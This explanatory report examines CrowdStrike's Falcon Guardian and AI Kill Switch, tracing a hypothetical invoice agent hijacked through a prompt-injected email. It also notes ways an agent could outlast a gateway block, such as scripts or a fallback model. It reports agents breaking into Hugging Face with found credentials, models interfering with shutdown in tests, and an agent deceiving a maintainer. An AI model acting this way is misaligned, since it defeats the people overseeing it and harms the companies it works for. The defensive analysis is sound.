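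Agentic IdP is meant to separate them. When Guardian discovers the invoice agent, Agentic IdP registers it in a directory and issues it a cryptographic identity, which CrowdStrike (2026) says nobody can fake or share. The agent receives no lasting password. If it needs the mailbox and Continuous Identity allows access, Agentic IdP arranges a token that works only for that purpose and only until the task ends. Paying the invoice would take a separate decision. According to CrowdStrike's blog post on the product (2026), the system links each action to the agent and to the accountant behind it, even if the agent delegates work to other agents.

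Shipley illustrated the benefit with a finance employee who asks an agent for a report. The agent decides it needs a developer's code repository, which the employee has no right to open. *Blast radius shrinks with CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian* (Villamil, 2026) reports that the request fails because, with Agentic IdP, the agent can never have more access than the employee.

Shipley also said that separate identities could prevent agents like those that broke into Hugging Face in July from collaborating on systems they had no right to use. This might have helped with the shared internal system where OpenAI's agents left messages for one another. It would have helped less with the Hugging Face credentials that one agent found on the public internet, because OpenAI's identity provider would not have controlled them.

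For the manufacturer, limiting an agent's access to the length of a task would mainly limit the damage outside that task. A hijacked invoice agent could not open the payroll files, but it could still pay the fraudster, since paying invoices is its job. According to Montenegro's analysis, published on 8 September, CrowdStrike described Agentic IdP as forthcoming rather than shipping.

### What was missing in September

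Montenegro lists Guardian as generally available at launch, but important parts were not ready. CrowdStrike's AI gateway was still in pre-beta, and the company planned to release it in the fourth quarter of fiscal 2027, which runs from November to January. Until then, customers who wanted to control their AI traffic centrally needed another company's gateway. Falcon Complete for Guardian, a service in which CrowdStrike's analysts watch a customer's agents around the clock, was due by the end of October. NAND Research lists a third service, which hunts for signs of attacks on agents, as unavailable at launch, but CrowdStrike said that customers could already use it.

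CrowdStrike also gave conflicting accounts of whether Guardian could find agents on Linux, an operating system common on rented servers. Its launch blog post included Linux, but its press release the same day mentioned only Windows and macOS. In late November the product page still listed Linux discovery as "coming soon".

Guardian also had no kill switch for rogue agents. Villamil reports that Shipley said in an interview at the Las Vegas conference that CrowdStrike did not yet have one, at least not in the form customers might expect, but that the idea was worth exploring. Customers did already have cruder ways to stop agents. The manufacturer could disconnect the accountant's laptop from the network, but this would interrupt the accountant's other work. It could ban Claude Code, but that would stop every other employee from using it. Neither measure would stop a copy of the invoice agent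 running on a server that Guardian did not cover.

Shipley described safety as a shared responsibility between CrowdStrike and its customers, since only a customer knows which of its systems are critical.

### How well the argument for the endpoint holds up

In July CrowdStrike claimed that there was "only one vantage point" for observing and controlling agents in real time, and that this was the endpoint. CrowdStrike argues in its white paper that agents open files, start programs and use credentials on the device, and that many of these actions never cross a network, so a gateway or firewall would miss them. For a coding agent this is convincing. If Claude Code deletes a project folder on a developer's laptop, a gateway might detect the model's instruction, but only software on the laptop can confirm that the folder is gone. NAND Research also considers the basic premise sound, though it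 thinks CrowdStrike's advantage is weakest against SentinelOne, a rival that also started with endpoint security.

The argument fits the invoice agent less well, because the mail system, supplier database and payment system probably all run on other computers. A sensor on the accountant's laptop can record the payment order being sent, but the payment itself happens elsewhere. If the manufacturer moves the agent to the cloud, the laptop is no longer involved.

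CrowdStrike uses other methods there. In March it announced a tool for containers, the self-contained packages in which companies often run cloud software. The tool intercepts requests that an application sends to a model in OpenAI's standard format and passes them to the prompt filter. Security staff can then isolate or terminate the application. Mitchell (2026) reports in *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian for AI agents* that, for applications built on Google Cloud, CrowdStrike is putting Guardian's checks into Google's Agent Gateway. Both methods inspect traffic to or from a model without needing a sensor on an employee's device.

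Agents inside other companies' applications are harder still to reach. If the manufacturer built its invoice agent in Copilot Studio, the agent would run on Microsoft's servers, where the manufacturer cannot install the Falcon sensor. Microsoft does let outside security products check such an agent's actions. Before the agent uses a tool, Copilot Studio sends the tool's name and the request's details to Falcon AIDR, which must reply with "allow" or "block" within a time limit, according to CrowdStrike's *Falcon AIDR Now Protects Copilot Studio Agents and Claude Code* (2026). This check could stop a payment before it happened, but CrowdStrike can perform it only as long as Microsoft allows it. For agents in Salesforce's Agentforce, the tools CrowdStrike announced in March showed customers each agent's permissions and owner, which helped them reduce excessive access but did not stop individual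 actions.

CrowdStrike concedes part of this in its white paper, where it says that endpoints, cloud systems and web-based applications all matter, and that a product securing only one of them "is not a true AIDR platform". When it agreed to buy Pangea in 2025, it said that AI is in the cloud and in data centres as well as on endpoints. The evidence supports the claim that the endpoint gives the fullest view of agents that run on it, and that companies need other controls for the rest. This is narrower than the claim CrowdStrike made in July.

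Those other controls have blind spots too. Raj Rajamani, chief executive of JetStream Security, a CrowdStrike gateway partner, said in the June announcement that gateways alone provide only "surface-level visibility". But a gateway can refuse requests from any machine that sends its AI traffic through it, including laptops and cloud servers, and CrowdStrike chose the gateway for the first version of its kill switch.

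## 3 November 2026: how the AI Kill Switch works

CrowdStrike released the AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026. When an administrator triggers it, an AI gateway stops forwarding requests to the chosen AI model, and an agent that depends on that model cannot decide what to do next. CrowdStrike also announced a more powerful switch that would shut an agent down on the device where it runs and withdraw its access to other systems. That version was not available at launch, and in late November CrowdStrike's product page still offered only the gateway block.

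### What customers could use on launch day

The switch needs a gateway that the customer has connected to Falcon Guardian. This can be CrowdStrike's own Falcon AI Gateway or another company's, according to EconoTimes. CrowdStrike's gateway was in pre-beta in September, but by 3 November the company was calling it generally available. Guardian customers pay nothing extra for the gateway, though CrowdStrike's announcement gave no price for Guardian.

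Anuraag Gutgutia, co-founder of the gateway maker TrueFoundry, said in CrowdStrike's June announcement of its gateway partnerships that customers build their AI applications across several gateways. A company with several gateways would have to connect each one to Guardian, because agents behind an unconnected gateway would keep their model access.

After an administrator triggers the switch, the gateway refuses the invoice agent's requests instead of forwarding them to a developer such as Anthropic. The developer's model continues to serve everyone else. Under Lieu's bill, by contrast, the developer would carry out the shutdown, which could affect all of its customers.

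What the agent does next depends on its program. A simple program ends with an error message. Another might retry every few seconds and so resume as soon as the administrator lifts the block.

Some programs can also fall back on a second model. According to *Secure AI agents everywhere they operate*, CrowdStrike's product page for Guardian, the switch cuts off access to "designated AI models and providers", so the administrator chooses which models to block, not which agents. If the administrator blocks only Anthropic's models and the invoice agent can also reach an OpenAI model through the same gateway, the agent may keep running on the OpenAI model.

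### What CrowdStrike promised for later

EconoTimes reported on launch day that CrowdStrike plans to let the kill switch terminate agents on endpoints soon, but the company has given no date. It is also developing ways to contain agents through their accounts and in cloud environments, web-based applications and browsers. According to *CrowdStrike представила інструмент AI Kill Switch для блокування автономних AI-агентів* (2026), in the Ukrainian trade publication Компьютерное Обозрение, Falcon Next-Gen Identity Security would withdraw an agent's permissions, Falcon Shield would act within web-based applications, and the Falcon Seraphic Enterprise Browser would end an agent's browser sessions.

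Stopping an agent completely takes several controls, because its parts are in several places. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) makes this point about powerful AI systems, which run across many computers and have "no single plug to pull". Companies are therefore trying to combine tools that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the agents and shut off the resources they need. The invoice agent has the same problem on a small scale, since its program, its model and the payment system are in different places.

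In late November the parts of the switch stood as follows, going by EconoTimes' launch report and CrowdStrike's product page:

| What the switch would do | Status |
|---|---|
| Block chosen models or providers at the gateway | Available since 3 November |
| Block one type of agent at the gateway | "Coming soon" |
| Terminate an agent on its device | Promised soon at launch, with no date; not yet on the product page |
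| Withdraw an agent's permissions | In development at launch; not yet on the product page |
| Contain an agent in cloud environments, web-based applications and browsers | In development at launch; not yet on the product page |

Customers can already take some of these steps separately, by banning a type of agent, disconnecting a laptop or withdrawing an agent's credentials. The promised switch would coordinate these measures and aim them at a single agent. In an emergency, that could save staff the minutes they would otherwise spend working through several products in turn.

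### How the news coverage got ahead of the product

Many reports described the promised switch as if it already worked. *Ügynök-likvidátort rakott a Falcon Guardianbe a CrowdStrike* (2026), from Hungary's HWSW, said the system could immediately stop a problematic agent, prevent it from restarting and end its network access. *La société de cybersécurité CrowdStrike a lancé un « kill switch »*, on the French site Developpez.com, and *CrowdStrike 宣称能立即阻止失控 AI 智能体* (2026), DoNews' Chinese summary of a CNBC report, listed the same three abilities. The American site CSO Online did the same in a passage that Slashdot quotes.

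Компьютерное Обозрение was more accurate. It explained the gateway block correctly and described the measures for accounts, applications and browsers as plans, but it described stopping agents on the device in the present tense.

The reporters were following CrowdStrike's press release. In the passages that Slashdot reproduces, CrowdStrike wrote in the present tense that a defender "can terminate" an agent "where it runs", keep it from restarting and remove its access to the company's network. Elsewhere in the release, CrowdStrike wrote in the future tense that the switch "will give the security decision-maker the final control". It also wrote that this control "starts on the endpoint", although the first working version started at the gateway. A reporter on a deadline could easily mistake all of this for a description of the finished product.

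A second release that day may have added to the confusion. Its subtitle put the AI Kill Switch in the same sentence as Guardian's hooks, network inspection and endpoint controls (CrowdStrike, 2026). Those controls act on the device, but they are separate from the switch.

In its blog, CrowdStrike (2026) described the launch more cautiously, as quick control over "AI model access" that would "lay the foundation for coordinated agent containment". This agrees with EconoTimes and the later product page, so there is good evidence that only the gateway block was live, though nearly all of it ultimately comes from CrowdStrike. But on the product page CrowdStrike also advertises Guardian as a way to "stop rogue agents across every AI control point", which is much broader than what it offers there under the kill switch heading.

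CrowdStrike's June release on gateways included a standard warning that unreleased features may change and that customers should base purchases on what is currently available. A manufacturer that had read only the November news would have found that advice hard to follow, and might have bought Guardian expecting a button that closes the invoice agent on the accountant's laptop.

### Stopping the invoice agent

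Suppose the invoice agent runs in Claude Code on the accountant's laptop and reaches Anthropic's model through Falcon AI Gateway. The accountant asks it to pay 40 invoices. One is from the packaging firm for €12,000, and a fraudster has hidden a line with a new account number in the email containing it. The manufacturer has set Guardian's prompt filter to report suspicious text without blocking it, so the security team gets an alert and the agent keeps working.

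An administrator reviews the alert. Guardian's record shows the accountant's request, the email and the tools the agent has used since reading it. The administrator concludes that somebody is attacking the agent and triggers the switch for Anthropic's models. According to the press release, only someone the company has authorised can do this. Guardian passes the order to the gateway, which refuses the agent's next request. The action goes into an audit trail, from which the manufacturer should later be able to establish who stopped what and when.

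How much damage this prevents depends on where the agent is in its loop. If the agent has only just read the email, it still needs a response from the model before it can act on the invoice, so the fraudster gets nothing. But if the model has already replied with a payment order, the agent's program can run the payment tool without calling the model again, and the €12,000 may leave the company while the gateway is refusing requests. The agent could not then send its usual confirmation email, because that requires another response from the model.

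Scripts are a bigger problem. For a repetitive job like this, a coding agent may well write a short program that pays all 40 invoices. Once started, the script runs without the model. At three seconds per payment, it would finish in two minutes. If an administrator triggered the switch after one minute, the agent would be cut off from its model, but the script would still pay the remaining 20 invoices. To stop it, somebody would have to close the script on the laptop, disconnect the laptop, or withdraw the agent's access to the payment system.

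The promised endpoint version should help most here, because CrowdStrike could use the Falcon sensor's record of programs to find the script and close it along with the agent. To recover money the bank has already transferred, the manufacturer would still have to call the bank.

Somebody must also decide when to restore access. The administrator should first remove the fraudster's email, since it could deceive the restarted agent again. The manufacturer also needs to compare the payments with the invoices. The interruption may have left some invoices paid but not marked as paid, and a restarted agent with no record of the first run could pay them again.

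### Stopping one agent or stopping all of them

AJ Shipley, CrowdStrike's chief product officer, told reporters before the conference that administrators could use the switch "with surgical precision". They could also "pull the circuit breaker and shut down all AI" until they considered it safe to run again, Alspach reports.

The circuit breaker is easier to reconcile with the product as it stood in late November. Suppose the manufacturer's software developers also use Claude Code through the gateway, and its customer-service chatbot runs on an OpenAI model. If the administrator blocks Anthropic, the invoice agent and every developer's coding agent stop, but the chatbot continues. If the administrator blocks every provider, everything that goes through the gateway stops. The administrator cannot stop only the invoice agent with the published controls.

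CrowdStrike lists blocking by type of agent as coming soon. This would be more precise, but might still not be precise enough for this manufacturer. Guardian's existing access rules treat Claude Code as one type, and if the new control does the same, blocking that type will stop both the invoice agent and the developers' agents.

The manufacturer could work around this by giving the invoice agent its own gateway, or a model that the company uses for nothing else. Blocking that gateway's traffic or that model would then affect only the invoice agent. But the manufacturer would have to set this up in advance for every agent it might want to stop separately.

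At least one competitor advertises finer control. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company that sells software for connecting applications, offers an Agent Kill Switch that also works through a gateway. MuleSoft says customers can stop a single request, a session, one running copy of an agent, or everything belonging to a tenant (a whole customer or division that shares the system). The company presents this as a way to stop one rogue agent without "taking down the twelve agents running correctly alongside it". This is also a vendor's description of its own product, but it shows that a gateway can in principle distinguish between agents. CrowdStrike's early limits therefore probably reflect how much it had finished by November rather than a weakness of gateways.

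A broad stop can still be the right choice. The fraudster might have sent the same email to dozens of agents, and the security team might not know which ones had read it. The team might also suspect the model itself, for example after an update that makes it ignore instructions. In either case, picking out agents one at a time would take too long. A broad stop also interrupts harmless work, however, and Компьютерное Обозрение warns that cutting off an agent that runs payments or logistics could bring a whole company to a halt.

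### Why a person has to trigger it

Shipley said of the switch, "A human makes that decision," and said this person would have all the context needed. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, said in the press release that the switch "puts power in the hands of the people".

There are also practical reasons for this choice. Guardian's alerts will sometimes be wrong, and the software may not have the information to tell. An agent that splits a €12,000 invoice into two payments might be evading the manager's approval, or the supplier might have asked for two instalments. The administrator can phone the accountant to find out. If the switch were automatic, attackers could also shut down the manufacturer's AI repeatedly by sending emails that look like prompt injection.

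The disadvantage is delay, because the switch waits for an administrator. It shortens the time between the decision and the stop, but not the time it takes to notice the problem and decide. In the example of the 40 invoices, two minutes was already too long. CrowdStrike itself argued when it launched Guardian that "AI hasn't changed the attack, it has changed its speed". Компьютерное Обозрение presents the switch as the solution to agents acting too quickly for analysts to respond by hand, but an administrator still has to use the switch by hand.

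Guardian can respond faster to individual actions. If the manufacturer sets the prompt filter to block, it can reject the fraudster's email without waiting for a person, and a hook can block a single use of a tool in a supported agent. A mistake there would delay one invoice, whereas using the switch wrongly could stop all of the company's agents. It seems reasonable to block individual actions automatically and leave the switch to a person, provided that somebody is available to use it. A manufacturer whose agents work through the night would need an authorised administrator on call.

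### A switch outside the model

Kurtz's main technical argument for the switch is that it "lives outside the model", where an agent "can't argue with it, rewrite it, or wait it out", as he wrote in a post on X that Otto quotes.

The gateway is ordinary software, so it can block a model without relying on the model to follow an instruction. When the administrator blocks a model, the gateway checks where each request is going and refuses those going to that model. If the manufacturer instead put the rule in the model's instructions, telling its agent to stop whenever the security team sends a certain message, the model might misread the rule or follow the fraudster's email. In some tests, models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down.

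Kurtz is right that an agent cannot argue with a gateway, but it may be able to argue with the administrator. An agent with email access could write to the security team and claim that the suspicious payment was legitimate. This is plausible because one agent in the AI Security Institute's tests ran a campaign of deception to win a software maintainer's approval. The administrator should therefore rely on Guardian's record of what the agent did and give little weight to the agent's own account.

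Whether an agent can rewrite the switch depends on its permissions. The invoice agent has the accountant's permissions, which normally don't include changing the settings of a gateway on another server. An agent that helps the IT department might have that permission, or might find a password that grants it, as one of OpenAI's agents did with Hugging Face's credentials in July. A company should keep the switch's controls out of reach of every agent it may need to stop.

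The gateway is harder for an agent to reach than software on the agent's own device, an advantage that CrowdStrike's case for the endpoint leaves out. In its September press release, CrowdStrike called the endpoint "the only enforcement point with complete execution visibility". Being on the same device makes the agent easier to watch, but CrowdStrike will also have to protect the endpoint version of the switch from the programs it is supposed to terminate.

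From Shipley's account, a block appears to last until a person lifts it. The agent's program can keep retrying, but the retries achieve nothing until then. A script that the agent has already started can keep running during the block.

### How Kurtz makes the case for the switch

In the post on X, Kurtz also argued that companies can use more agents if they are certain they can stop "any agent". Supporters of Lieu's bill make the same argument when they compare shutdown controls to brakes. The argument is sensible, but also convenient for a company that sells a product to secure those agents. It depends on being able to stop any agent, which the switch could not yet do. As HWSW points out, the switch can stop only agents in environments that Guardian oversees, and in November those agents also had to use a connected gateway.

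According to DoNews, Kurtz told CNBC that everybody had been building agents without a button to turn them off. This is an exaggeration, because users could always close an agent's program, though companies often lacked a central control that worked across many machines. Kurtz also compared the switch to an airbag, which a car needs even though it is designed to drive safely. Unlike an airbag, which deploys automatically in a fraction of a second, the AI Kill Switch needs a person to notice the problem and activate it.

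Kurtz also used the launch to answer calls for slower AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged the industry to slow down because of safety concerns, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had supported the idea. Kurtz replied in the Barcelona keynote that a slowdown would do nothing about the dangers companies already face, because powerful models are everywhere, including in the hands of attackers. The switch can stop a company's own agent after an attacker has hijacked it, but it can't stop an attacker's agent, which does not send its requests through the victim's gateway.

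### Claude Cowork

Kurtz cited Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, as an example of customer demand. CrowdStrike and Anthropic are working together to secure it. According to DoNews, Kurtz told CNBC that customers had told Anthropic they needed CrowdStrike before they could deploy Anthropic's AI. Kurtz has an interest in telling this story, and DoNews doesn't name any of the customers in its summary of the interview.

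In late November, CrowdStrike's product page did not list Cowork among the agents that support Guardian's hooks, so a company that adopts Cowork should not assume that Guardian can block a single action from inside it, such as sending a file to the wrong person. The AI Kill Switch could cut Cowork off from its model only if the company had routed Cowork's requests through a connected gateway. In its November form, it would also cut off any other agent using that model through the same gateway.

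## What the AI Kill Switch can and cannot stop

Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, says in a CSO Online article quoted by Slashdot that a kill switch may prevent an agent's further actions but won't necessarily reverse earlier ones. How well it works will depend on how quickly someone detects the abnormal behaviour, which environments the switch covers, and whether an attacker has compromised the agent or the security system.

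### What the agent has already done

Kaushik lists four things that may remain after an agent is stopped: data it has accessed, systems it has changed, messages it has sent and transactions it has started. The invoice agent could leave all four in under a minute. For example, a fraudster's email could lead it to read a confidential price list, replace the packaging firm's account number in the supplier database, email the price list to the fraudster and order a €12,000 payment before an administrator triggers the switch.

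The bank may be able to recover the payment if the manufacturer calls quickly, but nobody can recover the price list. The database entry is the easiest to repair, from a backup, but it is also easy to overlook. If it isn't corrected and the accountant pays the packaging firm's next invoice by hand, that money will go to the fraudster too, even though the agent has stopped.

CrowdStrike does not advertise the switch as a way to undo what an agent has done. Subin reports that Daniel Bernard, CrowdStrike's chief business officer, told CNBC the choice is "very binary": a customer either kills the agent or doesn't, "and then you report on that". CrowdStrike offers Guardian's records for dealing with damage already done. An investigator could use them to find the altered account number, but the manufacturer would have to correct it.

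The manufacturer can set up its systems so that some of the agent's actions are reversible. For example, if its payment system holds every payment from the agent for an hour, suppliers get their money an hour later, but an administrator who stops the agent can also cancel any payments still on hold.

### Noticing that something is wrong

An administrator won't use the switch on an agent that nobody suspects. CrowdStrike's behaviour-learning software, which its *Watch the Fal.Con Europe keynotes* (2026) lists as Agent Insider Threat Detection, is meant to identify suspicious agents. But how unusual an action is doesn't reliably show whether it is harmful. The invoice agent might usually pay 40 invoices a day and legitimately pay 400 at the end of the month, while a single payment to a fraudster among the usual 40 would barely change the pattern. The software could flag every new account number,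 but then it would also flag honest suppliers that have changed banks.

AJ Shipley acknowledged in September that the company's system for containing agents isn't foolproof, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike’s Falcon Guardian shrinks an AI agent’s blast radius* (2026). Shipley wants customers to say which of their systems matter most. Analysts could then look at an alert about the payment system before one about the canteen menu, but they still might not know which payments the manufacturer would consider wrong. Montenegro raised this problem of unrecorded intent.

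### 150 actions in five minutes

For example, an agent that acts every two seconds would complete 150 actions if the administrator took five minutes to respond to Guardian's alert, and 1,800 if the administrator took an hour. If the switch triggered automatically within two seconds of the alert, the agent would complete about one action.

An automatic switch would not remove the delay before the alert. If Guardian detected the misbehavior after ten minutes, the agent would already have completed 300 actions. Automation could prevent only the 150 actions after the alert, so faster detection might help more.

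The harm also depends on what the agent does. Stopping it five minutes sooner changes little if it has already paid the fraudster and gone back to ordinary invoices. But an agent that deletes one customer record every two seconds will delete another 30 for each minute it keeps running.

However, an automatic switch would stop healthy agents whenever an alert was wrong. Suppose, again using invented figures, that Guardian raises 100 serious alerts in a year and only five concern agents that are doing harm. If a person takes five minutes over each alert and always decides correctly, the five harmful agents complete 750 actions in total before they are stopped, and the 95 healthy ones keep working. An automatic switch prevents nearly all of the 750 actions but interrupts the 95 healthy agents. If staff need ten minutes to check and restart each one, the manufacturer loses almost 16 hours of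 agents' work over the year.

Those interruptions are probably a bigger problem than 750 bad drafts when agents draft letters, but 16 hours of lost work is a small loss when an agent can send €12,000 with each action.

The comparison can be written as a formula. Let *p* be the share of alerts that are correct, *n* the number of harmful actions an automatic stop prevents, *h* the average harm from each action, and *c* the cost of stopping a healthy agent by mistake. An automatic stop is better when

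*p* × *n* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

With *p* at 5 percent and *n* at 150, the left side is 7.5*h* and the right side is 0.95*c*. Automatic stopping is therefore worthwhile if the average harmful action does more than about an eighth as much harm as a mistaken stop. That threshold is low, given that 95 of every 100 alerts are false.

Automatic stops are much harder to justify when the switch can't isolate one agent. As of late November, CrowdStrike's switch blocked whole models or providers. If 40 of the manufacturer's agents share a model, a mistaken stop interrupts all 40 and costs roughly 40 times as much. Automation would then make sense only if each harmful action cost at least about five times as much as interrupting one agent. CrowdStrike's decision to require a person is therefore easier to defend for the broad switch it has released than for the narrower one it has promised. For a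 single-agent switch, an automatic pause followed by human review could work better, at least where the agent handles money or can delete data.

### Narrower switches from other vendors

Several smaller companies already advertise ways to stop one agent at a time. Straiker, an AI-security startup, introduced its Agentic Kill Switch in August, three months before CrowdStrike's launch. In *The Agentic Kill Switch*, a post on Straiker's blog, Shah (2026) calls the product the industry's first AI kill switch and promises that security staff can take an agent offline "in seconds".

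Straiker's *AI Agent Kill Switch* describes several degrees of intervention. Staff can cut off the agent's tools, suspend its session, isolate it or take it offline. Cutting off the payment tool could prevent a payment that the model has already ordered, which CrowdStrike's gateway block cannot do.

JetStream Security, one of CrowdStrike's gateway partners, has released a control also called AI Kill Switch. JetStream claims in *JetStream Releases 'AI Kill Switch' to Shut Down Individual Agents* that the control halts a compromised agent in seconds and leaves a customer's other agents running. It also recommends the control for agents that overspend or that a company must take offline for compliance reasons. For the manufacturer, such a control would stop the invoice agent without interrupting the software developers' agents. MuleSoft's gateway switch would do the same if it works as described.

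These are all vendors' claims about their own products. Straiker's switch is under human control, so the promised "seconds" presumably exclude the time a person takes to decide. In the illustration, the agent completes 150 actions while the administrator is deciding, and two more during a stop that takes four seconds. SecurityBrief US reported that Ankur Shah, Straiker's chief executive, argued at the launch that "'open a ticket' is not an incident response plan" for software that works outside business hours, which is a good argument for having a switch ready.

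Kaushik's warning about earlier actions applies to these products too. Stopping an agent by mistake causes less disruption with a narrower switch, but the switch doesn't undo payments or emails the agent has already sent.

### Agents the switch does not reach

CrowdStrike advertises protection across five "coverage planes" in its *AI Detection and Response*: endpoints, cloud systems, web-based applications, identities and networks. The switch available to customers in November acted only on the network, and only where an agent's requests passed through a connected gateway.

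CrowdStrike has responded by promising to extend the switch and by supporting other companies' gateways. In Barcelona, it also announced new integrations with Amazon's cloud services, including Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents. These extend CrowdStrike's protection to more agents, but protection can mean monitoring or filtering, so the kill switch does not necessarily cover them.

The manufacturer can use Guardian's inventory of agents to check which ones the switch would stop. Suppose the inventory lists 60 agents, and 45 of them send all their requests through a connected gateway. If an administrator blocks every provider, the other 15 will keep working. The manufacturer could connect those 15, restrict what they can do, or write down another way to stop each one. It would first have to find any agents missing from the inventory. According to Slashdot, the analysts in the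 CSO Online article consider the switch a good starting point, but similarly recommend that companies combine it with tools that discover unauthorised agents and monitor the known ones.

### If the security system fails

Kaushik's remaining condition is that neither the agent nor the security system has been compromised. CrowdStrike's design partly addresses this by placing the switch outside the model and allowing only an authorised administrator to trigger it. This protects the switch better against a misbehaving agent than against an intruder who controls the security system. Such an intruder might leave a harmful agent running or stop every agent in the company. The audit trail would help investigators afterwards, provided the intruder could not alter it.

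A fault can also cause harm without an intruder. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software caused an outage on its customers' computers.

This history matters more as CrowdStrike gains more power to stop software. Bernard described the switch to CNBC as killing a process "at the root", and said that CrowdStrike has "that level of access". The company's customers include the bank Santander and the shipping company Maersk. If many large companies rely on the same product to control their agents, they may all have trouble at the same time.

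The November version partly limits this risk because each customer's administrator gives the order for that customer's own gateways, so a mistaken decision at the manufacturer would not stop agents at Maersk. But customers who use CrowdStrike's gateway depend on the same software, and a faulty update could cut off agents at many companies at once or stop the switch from working when somebody needs it. In either case, the accountant's laptop would probably still work, and the accountant could pay urgent invoices by hand.

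The promised endpoint version could do more damage if it went wrong, because its purpose is to close programs on the device. If it mistook ordinary software for an agent, it might close programs that employees need. A software company can reduce this danger by sending each update to a few customers first and waiting before sending it to the rest. CrowdStrike could release updates to the kill switch software this way, but an order to stop an agent has to take effect without that delay. Before enabling the endpoint version, a customer could reasonably ask CrowdStrike how it separates stop orders from software updates.

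Customers can also keep a second way to stop an agent that doesn't depend on CrowdStrike, in case its platform fails. For example, the administrator of the manufacturer's payment system could disable the agent's account there. Somebody would have to practise this, and it would probably be slower than CrowdStrike's approach, in which a single platform shares information and coordinates the response across devices, cloud systems and accounts.

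### How a customer could test the switch

No independent test of the AI Kill Switch appears to have been published by late November. Analysts in the CSO Online article expect it to become clear how well the switch works only after companies have used it extensively in live systems. Until then, customers have only CrowdStrike's description and what they can find out themselves.

The manufacturer could start with a harmless agent that writes a numbered line in a file every two seconds and, after each line, asks its model what to do next. An administrator would trigger the switch, note the time, and count the lines written afterwards to see how quickly the block takes effect. Staff should also record which other agents stop, which ones don't, and how long everything takes to restart.

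A second exercise could measure how long the security team takes to decide whether to stop an agent. The team would receive a realistic alert without knowing it was a drill, and the manufacturer would time its decision. An authorised colleague would have to supervise so that nobody interrupted real work. If the decision took 20 minutes, an agent acting every two seconds would have completed 600 actions, and making the technical stop a few seconds faster would hardly matter.

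### The company's switch and the government's

The AI Kill Switch Act, Lieu and Moran's bill, would allow emergency orders, a different kind of power from CrowdStrike's switch. The table compares those orders with the version of the switch available to customers in late November.

| | CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch | An emergency order under the AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the power | An administrator whom the customer has authorised | The secretary of homeland security, who orders an AI company to act |
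| What it acts on | Requests to chosen models or providers through a connected gateway | The model itself, all users' access to it, or particular accounts and uses |
| Whose systems it covers | Those of the company that uses Falcon Guardian | Those of large AI companies that meet the bill's cost and revenue tests |
| What it would have done in the Hugging Face incident of summer 2026 | Nothing if only Hugging Face had it; at OpenAI, it could have cut off the agents once staff decided to, if their requests used a connected gateway | Probably nothing, because the break-in began in a test with an unreleased model |

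The switch would have added little at OpenAI, because the eight-day delay came before staff decided to stop anything. At the illustration's pace of one action every two seconds, a single agent could take 345,600 actions in eight days.

According to SiliconANGLE, Shipley said two months before the switch existed that between 1,000 and 1,400 agents had been "swarming to the problem" during the incident, and that Guardian would have made them visible in real time. If he is right, Guardian might have shortened the eight days by alerting OpenAI's staff sooner. But the staff had already misjudged earlier warning signs, and another alert would have helped only if they had understood it.

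Neither power can replace the other, because they apply to different failures. When the invoice agent pays a fraudster €12,000, the manufacturer needs to act within minutes, and the Department of Homeland Security would have no reason to know about it. Shutting down the model for every customer to stop that one agent would make no sense.

The reverse is true if an update leads a popular model to ignore its instructions at thousands of companies. Each company with a connected gateway could cut off its own agents, but companies without one would need another way to stop theirs. The model would also remain available to anyone who wanted to misuse it. An order to the developer could reach all of these users at once.

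CrowdStrike's switch works only when the customer's administrator uses it, so a manufacturer might leave a suspicious agent running because stopping it would delay a profitable order. Under the bill, by contrast, an AI company that ignored an emergency order would face daily fines.

A company's own switch can also cover its copies of open-weight models, which an order to the developer does not affect. If the manufacturer runs such a model on its own server, it can block the agent's requests to the model, as long as those requests go through a gateway the manufacturer controls.

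## 3 November 2026: the agreement to buy Fiddler AI

On the day it launched the AI Kill Switch, CrowdStrike agreed to buy Fiddler AI, a startup in Palo Alto, California. Companies use Fiddler's software to test AI agents before deploying them and to record what the agents do afterwards. CrowdStrike plans to sell the software as a new product, Falcon Observe.

### The price and the terms

The Wall Street Journal put the price of Fiddler at about $400 million, Otto reports. The Tech Buzz, a technology news site, cited unnamed sources who put it at roughly $300 million, according to *CrowdStrike Is Spending $495 Million to Police AI Agents* (Ehsan, 2026). The two outlets nearly agree on the combined price of Fiddler and Dreadnode ($495 million and about $500 million) but differ mainly on how it is split between the two startups. CrowdStrike has not confirmed either version.

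CrowdStrike will pay mostly in cash and the rest in stock that vests, which means the recipients get their shares over time as they meet certain conditions. Buyers often use vesting stock to keep a startup's founders and engineers from leaving. CrowdStrike can easily afford the deal, since it held about $5 billion in cash and even the higher price would use only 8 percent of that. It is harder to judge whether Fiddler is worth that much because, as Ehsan points out, CrowdStrike has not disclosed the startup's revenue.

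CrowdStrike expects to complete the purchase and make Falcon Observe generally available in the fourth quarter of its fiscal 2027, which ends on 31 January 2027. That is less than three months after the announcement, so the first version of Falcon Observe will probably be Fiddler's existing software with some connections to CrowdStrike's platform.

### From explaining predictions to watching agents

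Krishna Gade, Fiddler's chief executive, and Amit Paka founded the company in 2018. In a blog post about its latest funding round, Fiddler says the idea came from both founders' experience with machine-learning models that made important decisions the teams responsible couldn't explain. A conventional machine-learning model takes a fixed list of facts and returns a number or a category, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Fiddler's first product explained individual predictions. The company lists the US Navy among its users.

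Fiddler then began monitoring models for drift, a change in a model's inputs or behaviour after release. For example, a model that the manufacturer trained on invoices from German suppliers might do worse once the manufacturer starts buying from China. Drift software compares recent inputs and predictions with earlier ones and alerts staff when they differ too much. Fiddler extended its monitoring to agents as large companies began to deploy them.

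In January 2026 Fiddler raised $30 million in a round led by the investment firm RPS Ventures. Fiddler said this brought its total funding to $100 million. The startup database parsers.vc lists only two earlier rounds, of $10.2 million in 2019 and $32 million in 2021, which leaves its list almost $28 million short of that total. At $400 million, CrowdStrike would be paying four times the total funding Fiddler reported.

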